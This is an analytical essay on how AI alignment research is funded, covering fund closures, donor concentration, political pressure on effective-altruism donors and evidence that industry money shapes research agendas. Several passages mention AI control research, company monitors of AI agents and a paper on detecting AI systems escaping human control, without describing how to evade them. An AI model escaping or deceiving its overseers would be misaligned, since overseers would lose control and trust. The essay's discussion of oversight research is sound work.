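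The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 800 grants from 2017 onward, most of them small, and was an important source of money for independent researchers. It gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. When it closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, according to Manifund.

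The fund closed in a fairly considerate way. It had about $3.7 million left and reserved $2.8 million mainly for people who had already applied, with most of this going through Lightcone Commons. The rest helped start its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. By November the new fund had not yet made any of its grants public and was warning applicants to expect slower replies than usual. BlueDot offers faster decisions and grants of up to $200,000 for people moving into AI safety full-time, but those grants don't suit an independent theorist in the middle of a long project.

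The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been much more dependable in how much it gives than in how it chooses recipients. It has no obligation to give, but its record on amounts is good. In eleven rounds between 2019 and 2024, it never gave less than the lowest figure it had told applicants to expect, and it usually gave more than the highest, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In the first half of 2023, when former FTX grantees were looking for money, it distributed $21 million, more than twice its estimate.

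Applicants in 2026 had a harder time. The fund split its main round into three tracks. It expected to give $2 million to $4 million through one of them, called Freedom, but that track ended up with $31 million, about half of the round. In September Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. His company had declined to advance some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. It said it did not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI.

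The company had also asked a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. In earlier messages, it wrongly suggested that the panel could approve or veto the grants. Only four of the nine have been named, so applicants may not know whether a competitor commented on their work.

The fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth after paying him an earlier grant, and would not pay the rest of the recommended money. A donor may decide not to be associated with someone's views, and the fund at least gave a reason. But anyone who hires staff or gives up another job because of a recommendation takes a risk that a signed grant agreement could reduce.

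Private funding can also fail with less publicity. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money appears never to have arrived. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, paused its PhD fellowships in autumn 2026 while it reassessed them. Neither event threatened the field as a whole, but a doctoral student deciding whether to spend five years on alignment might well have chosen another subject.

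### Donors as political targets

Governments can tax private donors, investigate them or discourage people from taking their money. In January 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to identify possible investigations into diversity programmes at large organisations, including foundations with at least $500 million in assets. That May the House of Representatives passed a tax of up to 10% on the investment income of the largest private foundations, which then paid 1.39%, but the Senate dropped it. In September Trump ordered investigators to look into the funders of groups that officials linked to political violence. A few weeks earlier he had called for criminal charges against George Soros, one of the best-known donors to liberal causes.

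None of these measures was aimed at alignment, but a year later administration officials began attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of the people who built the field's main funders came from the movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military.

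A hostile post does not stop a grant, and the administration seems to dislike the donors more than the research. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a government group called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report in October on AI risks, including problems in controlling models, and asked Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. Research on control could therefore keep its public money while private funders came under attack.

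The donors' political activity makes them easier to attack. Moskovitz is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors. Hashim and Irwin also found that political action committees supporting AI safety, which raise money to influence elections, became a major force in the 2026 midterm campaign. If officials see alignment research and election spending as the work of one network, researchers could lose opportunities because of campaigns they had nothing to do with. A donor may also avoid useful but controversial grants to attract less attention, and outsiders would probably never find out.

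Funders in other countries offer some protection. Macroscopic is Swiss, Astralis has British and Swedish branches, and Jan Beckers's GTR fund is based in Berlin. Manifund expects the three to give about $210 million in 2026, 11% of the total. Astralis draws on more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, and refuses money from large AI companies and their employees. But it concentrates on safety and governance in Europe and Asia and does not accept unsolicited requests, so an American theorist who lost a grant could not apply there.

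### Would AI fortunes spread the risk?

Much of the money that could reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving comes from AI companies. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest IPO ever. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Two months earlier, Stan (2026) estimated in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that new giving could reach $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. That is more than twenty times what Manifund expects all the listed funders to give to AI safety in 2026, though much of the new money would probably go to other causes.

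New donors would bring different opinions about what to fund, which could help researchers whose approach Coefficient Giving dislikes. But many of these donors would own shares in the same few companies. Moskovitz, too, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). If that nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away depends on their value.

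Before the flotation, Manifund founder Austin Chen asked people who knew the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10%, and the respondent thought the true figure might be higher (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI.

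Suppose two donors each provide half of a research group's budget. Each has a 10% chance of losing 80% of their wealth over two years, and would cut their grants by the same proportion. The group has a 1% chance of losing 80% of its budget if the donors' fortunes are unrelated, but about a 10% chance if they own the same shares. The average loss is 8% of the budget in both cases.

One of the people Chen consulted thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth far less if AI slowed down. This argument is more convincing for work on next year's models than for long-horizon research. If powerful AI were twenty years away instead of five, a theory that takes ten years to develop would become more useful, but its funders would have less money to support it.

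AI companies could also lose their value even if AI progress doesn't slow. Competitors might drive prices down or, in an example Chen gives, the government might shut down Anthropic and favour another company's model. Alignment research would then be as urgent as before but have less money. A single event could therefore be both a political and a financial setback, even though the two risks look separate on a list of funders.

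Donors still have one good reason to keep some AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise when alignment research most urgently needs money. Money set aside for fast progress could stay in AI companies, but money for a ten-year award would be safer in assets that do not depend on them, because a slump in AI shares could otherwise leave donors unable to fund the later years.

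The OpenAI Foundation is a difficult case because its wealth comes largely from a single company and it is still building the staff and procedures a large funder needs. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under a programme it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety. Five months later, it had publicly named only three staff on that programme and offered researchers no way to apply. Even if all of the $250 million that Manifund expects arrives, alignment may get only a small part.

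Coefficient Giving has kept its own investments in AI companies out of its safety budget. By default, it plans to give its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). This reduces a conflict of interest, and a fall in those shares would not directly cut its grants. But the grants still depend on the wealth of Coefficient Giving's donors, which matters far more.

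### Making private money more dependable

The obvious remedy is to have several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that studies how AI systems can fail or deceive people, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it named its five main funders and argued that having a mix of funders would let it offer long-term jobs and survive changes in funding conditions.

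FAR.AI's five supporters are less independent than they look. One is Coefficient Giving, and another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, now gets almost half the money for its main round from Moskovitz. A third, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from what is now Coefficient Giving. An association of AI companies runs the fourth, the AI Safety Fund, which appears to be winding down. The fifth, Schmidt Sciences, lost the head of its AI safety programme to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November it had not announced the results of two funding calls, which were due that summer. FAR.AI is still better placed than a group with one supporter, because more grantmakers know its work, but a careful director would check where each supporter's money comes from before counting it as a separate source.

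Regranting, in which a donor gives other people budgets to hand out, makes researchers less dependent on one person's judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 outside "speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000, who can approve grants between its main rounds. A researcher rejected by one can try another. But if Tallinn stopped paying, all the speculators' budgets could disappear at once. The FTX Future Fund also used regrantors, and they lost their budgets when it collapsed.

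Speed can also make regranting careless. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried that the field might be returning to the "freewheeling" habits of 2022 and asked what Lightcone Commons could do better. Lightcone's fifteen evaluators can debate proposals with one another. Lightcone also keeps their assessments so that funders can learn whose judgement to trust, which is a sensible safeguard if funders use those records.

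Another weakness of private giving is that every donor would prefer someone else to pay first, which Lightcone's way of sharing costs addresses. If two donors giving $20 million and $5 million in a round both want to support a $1 million project, they pay $800,000 and $200,000 respectively, so neither gains by waiting. However, Lightcone Commons also promises donors that they can leave at any time and need make no advance commitment. These terms may attract cautious new donors, but they give a research group very little assurance of funding in its third or fourth year.

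Matching offers can bring in other donors too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has begun to make some grants as pledges to match outside donations, for example by giving two dollars for every one raised. This rewards a group for finding new supporters, but it also increases the loss when supporters leave. At that rate, until the pledge runs out, a group that loses $1 million from outside donors also loses $2 million in matching money.

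Publishing reasons for decisions costs much less. If a funder explains that it declined a renewal because it wants to leave the field, other funders need not assume the research was bad. Publishing grant terms would also help. On September 4, Stan reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant, and days later Coefficient Giving disclosed that it had recommended a grant of more than $70 million. These may be different grants, but Manifund could not find the larger one in Coefficient Giving's public database nearly two months later. A donor who wanted to fund the part of Redwood's work that still lacked money would not have known which part that was.

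Vague explanations for withdrawing funding can do harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said it found Wentworth's statements "objectionable" and "disturbing". Other researchers who depend on the fund may say less in public, especially if they cannot tell which opinions would lose them a grant. A funder could publish its rules on conduct before applications open and let applicants answer an accusation privately before it announces a withdrawal.

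Reserves protect a group from a funding gap, whatever its cause. Lightcone estimates that a charitable grant application usually takes six months or more, so a group needs at least half a year's spending in the bank to survive one unsuccessful application. At $40 million a year, Resolution would need $20 million, an eighth of its grant. A group can rarely save this much from project money, because funders expect it to spend that money on the project, so a donor would have to give money specifically for a reserve.

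An exit grant is a promise of final support if the funder decides not to renew. If Coefficient Giving offered Resolution full funding for six months and half funding for another six, the promise would cost $30 million, but only if Coefficient Giving left. If the chance of leaving is 30%, the expected cost is $9 million, less than half the cost of the reserve. Resolution's staff would have a year to find another funder or publish what they had learned.

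The promise would be worthless if the donor had lost their wealth. To guard against that, the donor could give the $30 million to an independent trustee at the start and get it back if the grant is renewed. The trustee could keep the money in government bonds so that a crash in AI shares would not reduce it. But $30 million would also pay for most of another year at Redwood, and a donor who expects powerful AI within a few years may reasonably prefer to spend it there.

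## When does industry money bend research?

A donor who owns AI shares has some financial interest in what alignment researchers find. AI companies have a more direct interest, because evidence that a training method is unsafe could delay a product or lead to regulation. They also employ many of the field's researchers, pay for some outside work and control the models that outsiders want to study.

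A company can capture research by funding some questions and ignoring others, by deciding who sees its data and models and on what terms, and by keeping awkward findings private or presenting them in a flattering way. It may also influence people it has never paid, if they hope for a job or a grant and do not want to seem hostile.

Someone has to decide to bury a finding, but much of the other influence industry money has on research can occur among honest people who have received no instructions.

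### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others counted irregular heartbeats instead and had results in days or weeks.

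Drug companies funded the researchers who counted heartbeats. With that money, the researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard even among researchers without company funding. Then a large randomised trial, reported in 1989, found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. The drugs are thought to have killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps more.

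Holman and Bruner (2017) point out in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that Morganroth already held his views before he worked with the companies. The companies chose him because of those views. When Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

Holman and Bruner use the term "industrial selection" for companies funding researchers whose methods already favor their products. To test whether this can mislead a field without corrupting anyone, they simulated 20 researchers comparing two treatments that worked 50% and 45% of the time. The researchers all learned correctly from their own data and their colleagues', but they used different methods, some of which made the worse treatment look better. A company paid for extra trials by the researchers whose methods favored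 its product. Occasionally a researcher left, and the replacement copied someone's methods, most often those of a productive colleague. The more the company spent, the less often the group settled on the better treatment.

Suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials a year, and four of them use methods that favor a company's product. Those four produce 20% of the evidence. If the company pays each of them to run 100 more trials, their share rises to 37%. If a public agency then rewards the four most productive researchers with funding for another 100 trials each, it rises to 48%. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public funder that rewarded productivity made the bias worse, while one that ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity reduced it.

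Alignment researchers also have to choose between quick and slow measures. They can find out within days whether a model refuses harmful requests, but may need years to learn whether a training method stays safe as models become more capable. If companies support researchers who prefer quick measures, and public funders then choose applicants by their publications, the slow work could shrink without anyone arguing against it.

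Any large funder with consistent preferences could bend research, including Coefficient Giving. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how to detect AI systems escaping human control, recommends philanthropic money that is fully independent of the AI companies, but warns that AI safety donors have their own assumptions about the risks. Company money is more worrying because the company profits from particular answers.

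### What medicine and nutrition show

Medicine has the best evidence that sponsorship is associated with different results, because many medical studies test whether a product works. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

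Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Too few papers covered harmful side effects to show whether sponsorship made a difference there.

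The sponsored studies were as well designed as the others by most of the usual checks, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results 83% as often as in the other studies, and a reader who checked only the methods would have missed this mismatch.

Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of products they already expect to work, which would produce good results without any bias. The reviewers still concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks miss. Choosing promising products would not explain why some trials' conclusions don't match their results, or why some trials are never published. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, described 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which were never published. Her talk appears in the National Academies'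 *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), which misreports the Cochrane result as "about 30 times" instead of about 1.3 times.

Sponsors often control the data as well. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in The Lancet in 2008 and 2009. The academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a research contractor taking part in only one of them. This shows who had the opportunity to influence the results, but not whether anyone did so.

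A company can steer research to its advantage by choosing the question, without interfering with the results. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and her colleagues of 36 articles on how sponsors shape research agendas. Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favour things they can sell. Food companies, for example, tend to fund more studies of single nutrients, which they can add to their products, than of whole diets.

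The remaining seven studies drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and found deliberate strategies to redirect whole fields of research. These studies are the best evidence of intent. But internal documents often become public through lawsuits, so they may come from companies that behaved unusually badly.

*Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) compared cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and found no significant difference in topics between those funded by industry and the rest. Few of the studies disclosed food industry money, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect.

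### What is known about AI

Studies of AI research mostly count financial ties and topics. An early example, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), examined computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding could be established, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

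Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 118 professors, so the share of the whole group with industry funding could be as low as 29%. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had a tie to the industry. Specialists without one were therefore hard to find. These ties do not show that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies intended it to.

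*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers were cited more often, were more insular, and tended to cite more recent work. They may have been cited more because companies fund researchers who were already successful. Even so, a public funder that rewards citations could reinforce the companies' choices, as in Holman and Bruner's simulations.

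*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes problems with models in use, in areas such as misinformation or medical advice.

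So the companies are not neglecting alignment, at least as this study defines it. Its definition includes fine-tuning and training on human feedback, which also make a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell. A company could publish a lot of this work without funding any proofs about debate. The study ends in March 2025 and cannot show whether commercial interests caused the pattern, but it gives some reason to look closely at which kinds of alignment research companies prefer.

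The form of a gift may matter too. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked funding acknowledgements to the use of AI models in 104,226 scientific papers. Researchers who received cloud credits from companies were less likely to work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Researchers who received donated hardware or time on shared supercomputers used open models more. This is only an association, since researchers may have sought credits because they wanted closed models. But someone studying how a network works internally needs its weights, which credits for a closed model don't provide.

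Social media research is a closer comparison than medicine in one respect, because the companies run the systems that outsiders study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. About half had an author with recent ties to a social media company, but only 20% of the papers revealed a tie anywhere in the text. Papers with ties were more common in research on how users share misinformation and rarer in research on how the platforms work. The study could not determine whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them.

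A company's control over its platform can affect research results even when the academics do nothing wrong. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 American election. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on the platform. Reviewers and editors did not know this when the papers were published. An alignment researcher who tests a model through a company's website has a similar problem, because the company could change the model or its filters during the study.

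There is also some direct evidence that companies control how their AI research sounds. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". In 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said she was fired, while Google said it accepted her resignation. Two episodes at one company cannot show how common this is, and outsiders rarely hear about papers that a company stops early.

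Evidence on how job prospects affect research is weaker still. A doctoral student may soon apply to the company whose model she is criticising, and it can pay far more than a university. This can affect what she works on even if nobody threatens her. *The ‘snowball effect’*, which concerns early-career funding from the alcohol industry, notes how little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek company money. Matt Clifford's move from ARIA to Anthropic raised the same concern about people who oversee research funders.

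| Evidence | Does it show influence on results? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The Cochrane review | Yes, as a consistent association | Sponsored drug and device studies favour the sponsor more often |
| Lundh and colleagues on Lancet trials | No | Sponsors usually took part in handling the data |
| Fabbri's review | No | Sponsors favour certain topics, sometimes deliberately |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | No | Financial ties |
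| *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* | No | Different citation patterns |
| Strauss and colleagues | No | Companies' choice of safety topics |
| Trišović and Sivaloganathan | No | An association between company credits and closed models |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues on social media papers | No | Ties, poor disclosure and a difference in topics |

None of the AI studies in the table shows that company money changed a finding about alignment. Applying the Cochrane figure of 1.27 to the field would be a mistake, because a drug trial tests a product that either works or doesn't, and much alignment research has no product. The evidence that companies influence which topics researchers study applies more readily, since this influence appears in several industries and doesn't require dishonesty.

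### Alignment research inside the companies

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received its 20%.

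OpenAI's promise to the team was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the team's share would have been 2% of it. Outsiders also had no way to check how much the team received. Managers could drop the four-year promise after ten months, so it gave the researchers less security than a two-year grant agreement.

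OpenAI still does alignment research. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in this work and concentrates on methods that can keep pace with more capable models. It gave no figures for computing or staff, so readers cannot compare its present effort with the old promise.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for a rule that companies devote a minimum share of their computing to safety research that outsiders can see. The paper models a company that divides its computing between safety, more capable AI and its customers. It finds that the company should shift computing from customers to safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. But if much of the progress on safety needs little computing, slowing work on capabilities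 helps more than adding computing for safety. A minimum share would therefore help large experiments more than it would help a theorist who mainly needs time.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the AI Security Institute, thinks AI companies' main weakness is a lack of variety. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, where researchers have better access to advanced models, but in *Reflections on AISI* he calls that belief "a bad take".

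Irving's explanation is that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training or complete access to a leading model's internals. People who do that work can easily come to believe, in good faith, that it is the part that matters. Shared tastes and some groupthink narrow the range further, until the companies are trying only a few of the available strategies. Irving doubts those few will be enough.

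He was about to start Resolution when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress what outsiders can offer. But he was also criticising his own earlier judgement, and OpenAI agrees with much of his argument. OpenAI accepts in its announcement that the companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, and says outsiders should pursue ideas that would still matter if today's leading methods stopped working.

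The companies do have real advantages. A method that works on a small network may fail on a very large one, and testing it in a full training run could cost more than the Alignment Project's entire £27 million. Company researchers can also get their work into use quickly. When the AI Security Institute began studying how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, no developer had such controls, according to Irving. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check what their AI agents have done.

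It makes sense for companies to run the experiments that only they can run, so a narrow range of research inside them is poor evidence of capture. That narrowness becomes harmful if outside funders copy the same priorities, or if researchers with other ideas can find jobs only at the companies.

### Who chooses, who publishes and who controls access

Companies also pay for outside research, and some arrangements give them much less control than others. The Alignment Project pools company money with public and philanthropic funds, and the AI Security Institute selects projects with outside experts. OpenAI says its contribution did not influence the selection and only let the fund support more proposals. This is plausible because OpenAI joined after reviewers had already assessed many of the proposals. At the average grant of £450,000, its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

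A government that wants a company to fund it again still has a reason not to offend that company. Abdalla and Abdalla raise this worry about Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre that got about a third of its money from industry. Some of the Alignment Project's funders may give applications extra scores. The government's control over selection would be more convincing if those scores were published or dropped.

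The AI Safety Fund began with a similar safeguard but later lost it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors contributed more than $10 million, and the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the money. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

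That announcement named 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. Most of their projects test or monitor AI systems, including for biological and cyber risks, which suits companies that need to check their next model. The Forum said it would spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects. These priorities can leave out long-horizon theory even if nobody steered the fund improperly. A better agreement would have named a replacement manager so that control did not pass to the companies by default.

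Nvidia's $250 million pledge of computing is less flexible than money because researchers cannot use it to pay salaries. They may also design experiments around whatever processors are on offer. The pledge's five-year term helps only if the company cannot end it early. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, so it has less reason than OpenAI to protect any one model, but it gains if safety researchers come to favour methods that need a lot of computing.

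Eligibility rules can also reflect a company's interests. Mercor, whose experts help train AI systems, is offering $5 million for safety research. Manifund reports that small startups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data. Mercor understandably doesn't want to fund its competitors, but a scientific panel would have no reason to exclude them.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it owns a stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, runs the foundation's programme that covers model safety. For every $10 billion of OpenAI shares the foundation holds, a 0.1% fall in the share price costs it $10 million. A $5 million grant that exposed a serious flaw in OpenAI's models could therefore cost the foundation far more than the grant. Applicants would have more reason to trust the foundation's decisions if outside reviewers had the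 final say, although the conflict is not evidence that its staff would reject such a proposal.

Astralis's ban on money from large AI companies and their employees prevents direct financial dependence on those companies, but the ban alone does not exclude investors who own shares in them. *Signals in the Noise* warns that company money passed through an intermediary can recreate the dependence, so a fund like this also needs to check where its donors' money came from.

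Coefficient Giving plans to give its AI shares, which could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, to a malaria charity. The plan is meant to keep its work on AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The OpenAI Foundation could not easily do the same, because it depends on its OpenAI shares.

The Alignment Project's restrictions on publishing may vary with the funder, so a company could influence results even when the government chooses the recipients. Contracts should therefore protect publication too. A company can reasonably ask for time to fix a security flaw before others learn of it, so a contract could allow a delay of, say, 90 days and otherwise leave the decision to the researchers. This protection should also cover negative results, since a company could do as much harm by discouraging a paper on a failed method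 as by editing one on a successful method.

None of these arrangements guarantees access to the models, and access is where companies keep the most power. A project funded entirely by Astralis may still need OpenAI's permission to study OpenAI's strongest system. Social media researchers have already lost access to company data. X, formerly Twitter, told some of them to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Researchers who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for the data, which turned out to omit nearly half of the users with identified political preferences.

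Losing access to a model halfway through a long alignment project could be as damaging as losing a grant. *Signals in the Noise* therefore endorses computing and model access from companies only under explicit agreements that protect researchers' priorities and their right to publish. Such an agreement could last as long as the grant, keep the same version of the model available and let the company withdraw it only for a stated security reason. Researchers without such an agreement can use open-weight models, which a company cannot take back after download, but they may not learn whether their results hold for the strongest systems.
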